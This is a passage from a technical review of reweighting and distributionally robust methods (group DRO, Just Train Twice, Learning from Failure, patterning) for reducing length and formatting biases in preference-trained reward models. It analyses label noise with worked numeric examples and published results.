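Regularization is needed because of the shape of the logistic loss. The loss's gradient with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), which is close to e^(−margin) when the margin is large. Multiplying an example's loss by 10 therefore has about the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 10, or 2.3. If the model can get every example right, training can increase the margins without limit, and an offset of 2.3 matters less and less.

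Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, cite earlier results showing that weights can change how fast such a model converges but not what it converges to, and that larger networks respond less to weights than smaller ones. Their own analysis covers the range between abundant data and a perfect fit. They consider a linear classifier with two classes, squared loss and normally distributed features. If δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples and π is the rare class's share of the data, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

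(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual weight, which makes the two classes count equally. If the rare class has 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the usual weight is 4, but equal error rates require a weight of 7. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight can make the error rates equal.

Reward models may largely avoid this problem because developers usually train them for about one pass over the data, and the labels are noisy. Most margins in the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained stayed close to zero, so weights could still change what those models learned. A single pass also means that each pair is new to the model when its loss is computed, so the group losses already estimate performance on unseen pairs. Sagawa and colleagues needed regularization because their training losses no longer estimated performance on unseen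 data.

However, one pass may be too short for the group weights to adapt. Training on 80,000 pairs in batches of 128 gives only 625 updates. With η = 0.01 and a steady difference of 0.5 between two groups' losses, the ratio of their weights is 1.6 after 100 updates and reaches 23 only at the end. A larger η would adapt the weights faster but make them noisier. More passes would let a large language model memorize the pairs, and the original problem would return.

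### What a group is when the data are pairs

Waterbirds has four groups because each of two labels can occur with each of two backgrounds. The same construction seems to work for pairs of responses, A and B. If the label is the winner and the spurious attribute is which response is longer, there are again four groups.

But the order of the responses is arbitrary. Swapping them turns "A won and A was longer" into "B won and B was longer" without changing the comparison or the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the winner's score minus the loser's. Grouping by label is therefore meaningless, and the four groups reduce to two: bias-aligned pairs, whose winner has more of the spurious feature, and bias-conflicting pairs, whose winner has less. Matched pairs, whose responses have the same amount of the feature, form a third group. The Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench correspond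 to bias-aligned, matched and bias-conflicting pairs, respectively.

Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these groups depend on the annotator's choice. A waterbird on land is on land whatever label it receives, but a pair of responses moves from the bias-aligned group to the bias-conflicting one if the annotator chooses the other response. The group weights therefore have a different effect here than in Waterbirds.

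Consider a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, and a comparison in which only response A has one. Let *p* be the probability that annotators prefer A. If A wins, the pair is bias-aligned and receives weight *a*. If B wins, it is bias-conflicting and receives weight *b*. The expected loss for a margin *m* = *r*(A) − *r*(B) is

−*a* *p* log σ(*m*) − *b* (1 − *p*) log σ(−*m*)

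and it is lowest at

*m* = log( *p*/(1 − *p*) ) + log(*a*/*b*)

Ordinary training would learn only the first term. The weights add the same constant, log(*a*/*b*), to the reward of every response with a list, and this constant cancels when both responses have lists. With a flexible reward model and enough data and training, weighting the groups is therefore equivalent to ordinary training followed by a fixed bonus or penalty for lists.

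The size of the constant matters because preferences are uncertain. In the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the response with a list won 65.5% of the time when only one response had list-style structure. Giving the two groups equal total weight sets *a*/*b* to 34.5/65.5, which makes the constant −0.64. If annotators like lists for their own sake, and this adds about 0.64 to the log-odds that they choose the response with a list, the penalty corrects the bias. If lists won because better writers use them, ordinary training would eventually have learned no bias, and the weights create a bias against lists. A penalty of 0.64 is enough to reverse the model's choice when annotators prefer the response with a list between 50% and 65% of the time. This may partly explain why balancing the data by length lowered overall accuracy in the test by Bu and colleagues. In Waterbirds,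 the bird almost completely determines the label, so a shift of this size rarely changes a prediction.

Weighting is easier to defend when the shortcut comes from short training. Balancing the groups makes winners and losers equal on the list feature on average, which removes the initial push toward lists. But with longer training, the same weights would produce the penalty.

### Length differences and combinations of features

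Many spurious features vary by degree. One response may be 5 tokens longer than the other, or 500. A developer could count a pair as matched if its responses differ in length by fewer than 50 tokens, but pairs with differences of 49 and 51 tokens would then fall into different groups.

Thresholds also conflict with the way a reward model scores responses. Suppose three responses to the same prompt have 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Under a 50-token threshold, the weights imply the same shift in the score difference for all three comparisons. But the reward model gives each response one score, so the shift between the shortest and the longest must equal the sum of the other two shifts. No set of scores can produce the same shift in all three comparisons unless that shift is zero. Training therefore results in a compromise that depends on how often each comparison occurs. Weights that change exponentially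 with the length difference avoid the conflict, because they correspond to a fixed penalty per token.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace fixed membership with probabilities. An image whose background contains both land and water might count 60% toward one group and 40% toward the other. The loss of group *g* becomes

(1/ñ_g) Σ Q_ig · loss_i + C/√ñ_g

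where Q_ig is the probability that example *i* belongs to group *g*, and ñ_g is the sum of these probabilities over all examples. A small classifier, trained on a few examples with known groups, estimates the probabilities for the rest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0%, about the same as the 90.7% that group DRO reached with a group label for every training image. On CelebA the method reached 89.4% with group labels for only 5% of the validation images, against 88.7% for fully labelled group DRO.

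This approach suits flattery or agreement, which a classifier has to detect and may misjudge. Length can be measured exactly by counting tokens, so probabilities would only soften the threshold, and the developer would still have to decide how many extra tokens make a response clearly longer.

Grouping pairs by several features creates a different problem, because the number of groups grows exponentially. For each feature, the winner can have more than the loser, the same amount or less, so *k* features give 3^*k* groups. Length, lists, bold type, flattery and agreement produce 243 groups, and ten features produce 59,049. With 80,000 pairs, 243 groups would contain 329 pairs each on average, but the informative groups, where the winner has less of several features than the loser, would be far smaller. Sagawa and colleagues used 4 or 6 groups in their main experiments and 64 in a supplementary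 one, and their bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of groups.

A developer could instead group the pairs by one feature at a time. Five features then give only 15 overlapping groups, but the model may do well on each of them while failing on pairs whose winner is both shorter and plainer. Grouping by length alone could also redirect optimization toward other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this happens when a developer corrects one of several correlated features that a reward model relies on. Grouping also can't help with a feature that nobody has identified. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) finds this limitation in most existing remedies for reward models.

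### When the worst group has the worst labels

A high loss does not always mean that a group has more to teach. Suppose preference data cover cooking and law, and annotators choose the worse response in 10% of the cooking pairs and 30% of the law pairs, with nothing in the text to indicate which labels are wrong. The best possible reward model predicts the better response with 90% confidence in cooking and 70% in law. Its losses are

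cooking: −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33
law: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Group DRO would keep increasing law's weight even if the model had nothing left to learn about law. At η = 0.01, the gap of 0.29 makes law's weight about 6 times cooking's after 625 steps, and the ratio keeps growing. A model with limited capacity would then become less accurate on cooking as it fit random errors in law.

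The usual response is to minimize the largest excess loss, or regret, across groups. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable on that group. In the example, both excess losses would be zero at the best model and the weights would stop changing. For cooking and law, it is reasonable to estimate the lowest achievable loss by training a separate model on each group and measuring its loss on held-out pairs.

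The correction fails when a shortcut such as length defines the groups. The shorter response wins every bias-conflicting pair, so a model trained on that group alone can bring its loss close to zero by always choosing the shorter response, whatever the content. A model trained only on the bias-aligned group can do the same by always choosing the longer one. Both estimated minimums are therefore close to zero, and subtracting them changes almost nothing.

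Wrong labels also concentrate in the bias-conflicting group, even if annotators are equally reliable on all pairs. Suppose exactly one response in each pair has a list, and that response is the better one in 90% of pairs. Suppose also that annotators ignore lists and choose the better response 90% of the time.

| Pair | Share of the data | Of these, wrong labels | Loss of an unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
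| Bias-aligned (the winner has the list) | 82% | 1.2% | 0.13 |
| Bias-conflicting (the loser has the list) | 18% | 50% | 1.20 |

Half of the bias-conflicting pairs are mislabeled. These pairs are the 9% of all pairs in which the better response lacked a list and won, and another 9% in which the better response had a list but lost because of an annotator's error.

The annotators have no bias here, so ordinary training with enough data would give lists no weight. Group DRO would treat the loss of 1.20 as a failure and increase the weight of the bias-conflicting pairs until the two groups' losses were equal, at about 0.51. By the formula for *m*, this amounts to subtracting 1.67 from the reward of every response with a list. When the better response has a list, the model's predicted probability that it wins falls from the correct 90% to 63%. The model still ranks these pairs correctly, but if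 the data included a few closer comparisons, it would choose the worse response in some of them. Methods that give more weight to a first model's errors have the same problem with wrong labels.

Having several people judge the same pair could help separate the two cases, because their disagreement shows how uncertain the label is. That would identify random errors but not a preference for lists that all annotators share. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses spurious correlations and wrong labels together for classifiers, but its method would need adapting to groups that change when the label changes.

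Group DRO can reduce performance in other language-model tasks with uneven groups. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models to identify types of communication in messages between patients and clinicians. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.91 points for broad categories and 1.64 for narrow ones. The paper's alternative tracks a moving average of each group's loss and gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult. It improved both scores on all four models. The moving average filters out random variation between batches, but a group with permanently noisy labels also remains difficult, so the method does not solve the problem of noisy labels.

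### Groups of annotators

Group DRO has already reached preference learning, but mostly with groups of a different kind. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to populations of annotators, such as people from different countries. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, looks for the policy π that minimizes

the maximum over *g* of the DPO loss of π on group *g*'s pairs

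The training procedure resembles that of Sagawa and colleagues, with a correction that keeps small groups from losing influence. The prompt also includes a description of the group, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different populations.

In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues compared the robust method with ordinary DPO and with weights based only on group size. It had the lowest worst-group loss, and its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

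Ramesh and colleagues also trained the language model Gemma 2B on survey questions, using answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). In each pair, the winner was the country's most popular answer and the loser was a random other answer. They replaced the DPO loss with a squared loss, which pulls the margin toward a fixed target so it cannot grow without limit. Over five runs, the robust version had higher accuracy and lower loss for the worst-off country than the same training without group weights. It gave the most weight to the two countries on which the model had done worst at the start. They note that the method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

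The experiment shows that group DRO can work with a preference loss, but it does not test shortcuts, because its groups are populations with different opinions. The design also cannot be applied to shortcuts unchanged. A user's country is known before the model answers, but whether a pair is bias-conflicting depends on which response won. Including that in the prompt would reveal the label during training, and the information would not exist when the model is in use.

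A later comparison found no overall gain from the method. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 359 pairs of answers about European financial regulation. On 100 new questions, language-model judges gave Group Robust Preference Optimization an average score of 2.06 out of 5, against 2.09 for DPO. The two methods were equally good at citing the right legal provisions. With so few training pairs, this is weak evidence about the method in general.

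Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses "group" in yet another sense, to mean several responses sampled for the same prompt. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines that algorithm with group DRO and explicitly distinguishes the two meanings.

### Protecting against any small shift

Other methods need no groups at all. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model for the worst dataset within a fixed distance ρ of the real one:

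minimize over *r* the maximum, over all D with distance(D, data) ≤ ρ, of the Bradley–Terry loss on D

They mainly used total variation distance, which is the share of the data that would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of preferences and tested them on others. Accuracy improved on average, with the largest gains on reasoning.

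This protection covers some reversals of a shortcut. In WebGPT the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, so moving 11.4% of the data would make the shorter response win 55.7% of the time instead. The corresponding figure is 26% for RLCD and 90% for Waterbirds. A radius of 0.2 would therefore cover a full reversal of the length pattern in WebGPT.

But it would also allow every other shift of that size, and training optimizes for the one with the highest loss. In each batch, the method of Mandal and colleagues moves weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. With 64 pairs and ρ = 0.2, that pair receives about 14 times its normal weight. It may be a rare pair in which a short answer was better, or just as well a labelling error. Group DRO at least averages the loss over many pairs that share a known feature.

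Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same principle to DPO to address changes in preferences between regions and demographic groups. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, extend it to a method that trains the policy by regression on reward differences, and prove that choosing the radius involves a trade-off. If the radius stays large enough to cover the true distribution, the worst-case estimation error shrinks with the number of pairs *n* as *n*^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With a radius that shrinks faster, the error can shrink as *n*^(−1/2), so halving it takes only 4 times as much data, but the radius is no longer guaranteed to cover the true distribution.

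Dr. DPO, another robust variant of DPO, which Rakhmasari and colleagues also tested, does the opposite of group DRO. It treats pairs with a high loss as probable labelling errors and gives them less weight. With its noise parameter β′ set to 1, a pair whose recorded winner has a predicted probability of 10% counts one ninth as much as a pair at 90%. This protects against random labelling errors, but in a model that relies on length it would also reduce the influence of the pairs that contradict the shortcut.

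### Evidence from reward models

No published experiment appears to apply group DRO to a reward model with bias-aligned, matched and bias-conflicting pairs as the groups. Bu and colleagues tested simple balancing for length, but apparently no one has tested it for several shortcuts together.

The nearest experiment is on policy training. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) automatically search for the division of the data into two groups that makes the policy's average rewards differ most. They then penalize that difference while training the policy with PPO, and let the policy move further from its starting point on difficult data. Their method outperformed ordinary PPO on dialogue and summarization. But the groups separate prompts with high rewards from prompts with low ones, and those rewards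 come from a reward model that may itself favor long answers, a preference that equalizing rewards between the groups does not remove.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that weighting pairs can change a reward model's biases. Their method, patterning, gives each training pair its own weight. They first train a reward model and sample many slightly different versions of it. If versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. They calculate these relations for the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, choose weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, and retrain from scratch.

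| Split | Unweighted | Weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |

The weights clearly had an effect, so this reward model was not in the state where weighting becomes useless. A fixed penalty on length and formatting would produce the same pattern, in which Hard gains what Easy loses and Normal, where both responses have the same style, hardly changes. The model became less biased without getting better at recognizing correct answers. It was still 17 points more accurate on Easy than on Hard, so some bias remained. On RewardBench 2, which was not used to set the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

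A second version set separate targets for each subject area. It gained 10.2 points on Hard and lost only 5.6 on Easy, and its average over RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. Wang and colleagues introduced the finer targets after the first version did much worse on safety prompts that a model should answer, a failure they traced to a small class of training pairs. The weights they computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so the weights seem to reflect properties of the data and not only of one model.

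*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also weights individual pairs. During training, it changes the surface of a response without changing its meaning and measures how far the margin moves. It gives less weight to pairs with large movements, which made the reward models more robust. The formula for *m* implies that if a pair would receive the same weight whichever response won, then *a* equals *b* and the weights have no effect on what a flexible model learns from unlimited data. The benefit would then have to come from limited data, limited capacity or short training.

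A direct test of group DRO would need little beyond Wang and colleagues' setup. One could train the same model on the same pairs with one weight for each of the three groups, set first by balancing and then by group DRO. If the results were similar to those of patterning, a count of tokens and formatting marks could replace the calculation for each pair, which takes much more compute.

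## Upweighting the pairs a biased model gets wrong

Group DRO works only if the developer can name the spurious feature and measure it in every pair. An alternative is to train a first model and upweight the examples it gets wrong. If that model relies on a shortcut, its errors should be mostly bias-conflicting examples, where the shortcut favors the wrong answer, so the developer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. This assumption holds fairly well for image classifiers but is much less safe for preference data, where a model can also disagree with a label because the label is wrong.

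### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned the premise into a simple procedure (JTT):

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only for T passes over the data.
2. Collect all training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
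4. Train the final model on the new set.

The first training run has to be short because a network that has fitted all its training data has no errors left to upweight. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first run made 40 to 60 passes through the data, and it got worse with fewer or more.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data. The fourth task is to recognize toxic online comments, where mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity.

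| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Contradiction | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT used no group labels in the training data and closed, on average, 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was about 4 points below that of the best method on each dataset.

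The Waterbirds error set fits the premise only loosely. Liu and colleagues' per-group figures imply that about 45% of the errors were bias-conflicting, compared with 5% of the training data. Another 53% were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. The first model probably missed some of these because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. These errors were useful too, since removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Preference pairs would not produce errors of this kind, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and so neither class is rare.

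When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work by giving certain groups more weight, and it matters little which images it selects from them.

JTT still needs some group labels, because the developer has to choose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Choosing them by average accuracy instead gave worst-group accuracies of 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than the ordinary models' in the table. The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to reach a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

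The error set should also stay fixed. Recomputing it from the final model's errors every 10 passes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%. A related method that repeatedly selects the examples with the highest current loss reached 75.9%, and the examples it selected kept changing. The method of Mandal and colleagues may have the same problem, because it also moves weight to the highest-loss pair in each batch.

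### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) train the biased model and the final model at the same time. They first studied images of handwritten digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit had that digit's usual color. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on a balanced test set, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A network trained to name the color reached almost 100%, although the digit predicted the color equally well. A spurious feature thus did harm only if it was easier to learn than the real task. When it was, the loss on bias-aligned images fell quickly, while the loss on bias-conflicting images first rose.

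To strengthen this early bias, Nam and colleagues train the first network with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled answer and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already finds easy count for more. The second network uses the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

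loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

The weight is close to 1 when only the biased network finds the example hard.

This raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0% on the colored digits, and from 22.7% to 41.4% on photographs in which each type of object had its own kind of image corruption. The gains depended on the special loss. When the first network was trained with an ordinary loss, the results were 49.9% and 25.2%, little or no improvement over ordinary training, because that network had already learned too much of the real task for its errors to be informative.

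In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure did worse than JTT on all four datasets, scoring 78.0% on Waterbirds. It also depended at least as much as JTT on a group-labelled validation set, and without one its Waterbirds result fell to 44.1%.

### The same procedure on pairs

With preference data, the error set consists of the pairs in which a first reward model scores the rejected response higher. The developer would then train a second reward model on data that includes λ copies of each of these pairs. Since reward models usually train for one pass, the developer could train the first model on part of the data and collect its errors on the rest.

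The Bradley–Terry loss already gives misranked pairs more influence. Its gradient has magnitude 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, a ratio of 7.4. But this extra influence fades as the model learns the pair, and it helps the margin settle at the log-odds of the annotators' choices. The factor λ applies throughout training and moves the margin away from that value.

The formula for group weights in the previous section gives the size of the shift. If the first model favors response A, labels in favor of A keep a weight of 1 and labels in favor of B get a weight of λ. JTT therefore shifts the log-odds of every comparison by log λ against the first model's ranking. If the first model ranks only by length, the shift penalizes the longer response, and the method amounts to weighting the bias-conflicting group. If the first model mostly ranks the better response higher, the shift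 penalizes better responses. When annotators choose the better response 80% of the time, its log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39. With λ = 4, the retrained model would then score both responses equally in every comparison that the first model ranked correctly, and a larger λ would reverse those rankings.

The loss that Nam and colleagues use for the biased network can be applied to preference pairs by setting p = σ(margin). With q = 0.7, the ratio of 7.4 falls to 1.8, so pairs that contradict the first model's early ranking affect its training much less. The loss comes from earlier work on training with wrong labels, where the aim was to ignore hard examples. It makes a network ignore both bias-conflicting and mislabeled examples, because both disagree with what the network learned first.

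### Wrong labels in the error set

A numerical example shows how much the method depends on the first model. In a set of 10,000 pairs, the longer response is better 60% of the time, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. One possible first model always prefers the longer response. Another identifies the truly better response in 90% of pairs, with its mistakes spread evenly over the data.

| Better response | Label | Pairs | Errors of the length-only model | Errors of the accurate model |
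|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | correct | 4,800 | 0 | 480 |
| Longer | wrong | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,080 |
| Shorter | correct | 3,200 | 3,200 | 320 |
| Shorter | wrong | 800 | 0 | 720 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 4,400 | 2,600 |

An error here is a disagreement with the label, because JTT has no other way to identify mistakes. The length-only model makes 4,400 errors, 27% of them on mislabeled pairs, and the accurate model makes 2,600, 69% of them on mislabeled pairs. With λ = 4, mislabeled pairs would account for 24% of the total training weight using the length-only model's errors and 42% using the accurate model's, compared with 20% before reweighting.

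JTT therefore needs a first model that relies mainly on length. A real reward model falls somewhere between the two in the table, and short training does not guarantee that it will be close to the length-only one. In the two-feature example based on the theory of Moya and colleagues, the core weight was larger than the spurious weight from the first step on.

A noise rate of 20% is near the low end of the estimates cited in two recent papers. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets may have corrupted labels. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates of 19% to 37% for labels from crowdworkers. Some of this noise may be legitimate disagreement. If two annotators each made independent errors on 20% of pairs, they would agree on 68% of pairs.

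Real labeling errors are also unlikely to be random. They should be more common when the two responses are close in quality, where a wrong label does less damage. Errors that follow a shared preference for longer answers are worse for JTT. These wrong labels match the bias, so a length-biased first model agrees with them and the mislabeled pairs never enter the error set.

Noise also affects the validation set. If its labels have the same 20% error rate, a perfect reward model scores 86% on the bias-aligned pairs and only 73% on the bias-conflicting ones. Choosing λ by worst-group accuracy would then favor a length-penalizing model over the perfect one. A benchmark such as RM-Bench avoids this problem because one response in each pair contains a known error.

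### Methods that drop the same pairs

Like Dr. DPO, other methods for noisy preferences reduce the influence of high-loss pairs or drop them. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues propose Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% to 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. Before each pass, the method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

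Zhang and colleagues divided preference pairs by their loss over several passes of training, then trained reward models on different subsets and optimized a policy against each. Judged on helpfulness against reference answers, the policy won 41% of the time when the reward model was trained only on pairs with a consistently low loss, 32% when it was trained on all the data, and 20% when it was trained only on pairs with a high loss. They then deliberately flipped 40% of the labels. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, 78% had flipped labels. JTT would have given extra weight to many of these mislabeled pairs.

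Filtering with two models raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. After training on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 77.6% with no added noise, and from 64.4% to 74.4% with 40% of labels flipped. A model that filtered its own data reached only 71.2% and 67.6%, which supports the idea that a single model reinforces its own errors. But RewardBench is a poor test for shortcuts, and two models that share a length bias would not filter out each other's biased selections.

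In the 10,000-pair example, the effect of filtering, like that of JTT, depends on the first model. Suppose a developer drops 2,000 pairs at random from the first model's error set. With the accurate model, this reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 8%. With the length-only model, about 1,450 of the dropped pairs are correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter response won. Dropping all 2,000 raises the share of pairs won by the longer response from 56% to 70%, which strengthens the shortcut.

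*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar filter that keeps pairs whose responses differ clearly in reward. In experiments with three open models, reward models trained on the filtered data were more accurate. But in the reward models that Singhal and colleagues examined, a large reward difference usually favored the longer response. If the filter takes its reward differences from such a model, it will select bias-aligned pairs.

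### Telling hard pairs from wrong labels

A developer cannot tell from overall accuracy which of the two situations they are in. Distinguishing hard pairs from mislabeled ones requires more information about each pair.

The most direct source is new labels from independent annotators, but as with group DRO, these cannot reveal a bias that all annotators share. Only the error set needs new labels, so the cost is moderate.

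A second model with different weaknesses could also help. In the example, the length-only model misranks 4,400 pairs. The accurate model agrees with the label on 3,000 of them, and only 120 of those labels (4%) are wrong, so upweighting just these pairs would avoid most of the noise. But a developer with such an accurate model would hardly need the procedure, and a moderately biased second model would exclude many of the pairs that should be upweighted.

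Learning from Failure makes a similar comparison automatically when it computes its weights. Suppose the biased model scores responses by length, the main model has learned to score them by quality, and all margins are 2 or −2. A correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.94 if the shorter response won and 0.50 if the longer one did. A mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.50 if the longer response was better and 0.06 if the shorter one was. Wrong labels make up 11% of the total weight, about half their share of the data. JTT lacks this protection against wrong labels because it uses only the first model. But the protection depends on the main model already scoring by quality. If it also relies on length, all these weights are close to 0.50 and the weighting has almost no effect.

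*DORM* uses a model's uncertainty. Its reward model scores each response several times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and the initial weight is

exp( uncertainty − γ · disagreement )

Uncertainty is the variance of the scores, disagreement is the distance between their average and the label, and γ balances the two. An example gets more weight if the model is unsure about it, and less if the model confidently contradicts its label. If the model has a confident length bias, the examples that could correct it would therefore get less weight.

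A further stage adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on 3,500 trusted validation examples. This stage accounted for most of the improvement and helped more than the rule for recognizing noise. On RewardBench, ordinary training reached 85.3%, the initial weights alone 86.4%, the validation stage alone 89.1% and the two together 90.2%. The experiments train models to predict numerical ratings instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss, and they assign one weight to each source dataset, so they do not test the selection of individual pairs.

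How a pair's loss changes during training may also help distinguish noisy pairs from bias-conflicting ones. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues describe noisy pairs as having persistently high and fluctuating losses, whereas in experiments by Nam and colleagues, the loss on bias-conflicting images eventually fell. But with enough training, a large network also memorizes wrong labels, so their loss falls too. And if training makes only a single pass over the data, the developer sees each pair's loss only once.

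### A test with images and text

No published experiment appears to apply JTT itself to preference pairs. The closest direct test, in *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), applies the weight formula from Learning from Failure to reward models that score answers to questions about an image. Such a model should check the answer against the image, but the text alone often reveals which answer won. In one dataset, for example, the losing answers were correct answers with false details added, and the reward model learned to penalize descriptions that went beyond the question.

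Li and colleagues trained reward models on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. On new pairs from the training dataset the models averaged 91.4%, and removing the images from both training and testing cost only 1.2 points. On the other two datasets they averaged 68.1%. The remedy trains a second reward model that never sees the images, and weights each pair by

loss without the image / (loss with the image + loss without the image)

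| | Ordinary reward model | Weighted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 91.4% | 90.2% |
| Other datasets | 68.1% | 78.5% |

Smaller versions of the model gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets. The weighted models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, choosing with an ordinary reward model lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the weighted model trained on the same data raised it to 44.5.

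This is good evidence that upweighting a biased model's errors can work with the Bradley–Terry loss, but the conditions were favorable. Li and colleagues knew where the shortcut was and could bias the second model by withholding the image, so they did not have to rely on short training or a special loss. With a text-only reward model, there is no equally clean way to remove quality from the input and leave the shortcut. Label noise was also low. The ordinary models agreed with 87% to 100% of held-out labels from their own dataset, compared with 61.5% for the reward model of Singhal and colleagues on WebGPT.

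### Weights from measured effects

Patterning, the method Wang and colleagues used to weight the Skywork pairs, estimates how each training pair affects the loss on held-out pairs whose correct answers are known. It doesn't need to determine why a model disagrees with a label, so it can lower the weight of a mislabeled pair even if the model's loss on that pair is high.

The estimate, called a susceptibility, comes from the slightly different versions of the reward model mentioned in the previous section. Wang and colleagues produce them by taking many small, noisy training steps that keep the trained model near its starting point. For each version they record the loss ℓ on a given training pair, the average training loss *L*, and the loss φ on one split of RM-Bench. The susceptibility is

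χ = −Cov( φ, ℓ − *L* )

where the covariance runs over all the versions. If χ is negative for the Hard split, more weight on the pair should lower the Hard loss.

This gives three numbers, one per split, for each of the 74,508 training pairs. The developer specifies a desired change in the three losses, and Wang and colleagues chose (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard. Patterning then finds the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it. The calculation is exact only for small changes, and the changes here were large. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and Wang and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in these pairs, overruling the original labels.

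Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, leaving overall RM-Bench accuracy almost unchanged (−0.4), but the effects varied by subject. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, so style no longer gave either split an advantage. In code, neither accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points.

The weights do more than correct for length. Their correlation with the winner's word count minus the loser's was only −0.23. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, at a similar overall strength. That model did better on Hard than on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more. A simple token count may therefore not replace the more compute-intensive calculation, though they did not test weights for three fixed groups.

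The weights did penalize length in one case where it was useful. On safety prompts that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correct response to these prompts is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 similar training pairs, in which a refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and over a quarter of them had negative weights. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss in accuracy from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard intact. JTT would probably have the same side effect with a length-biased first model, because it would upweight the pairs in which a short refusal had won.

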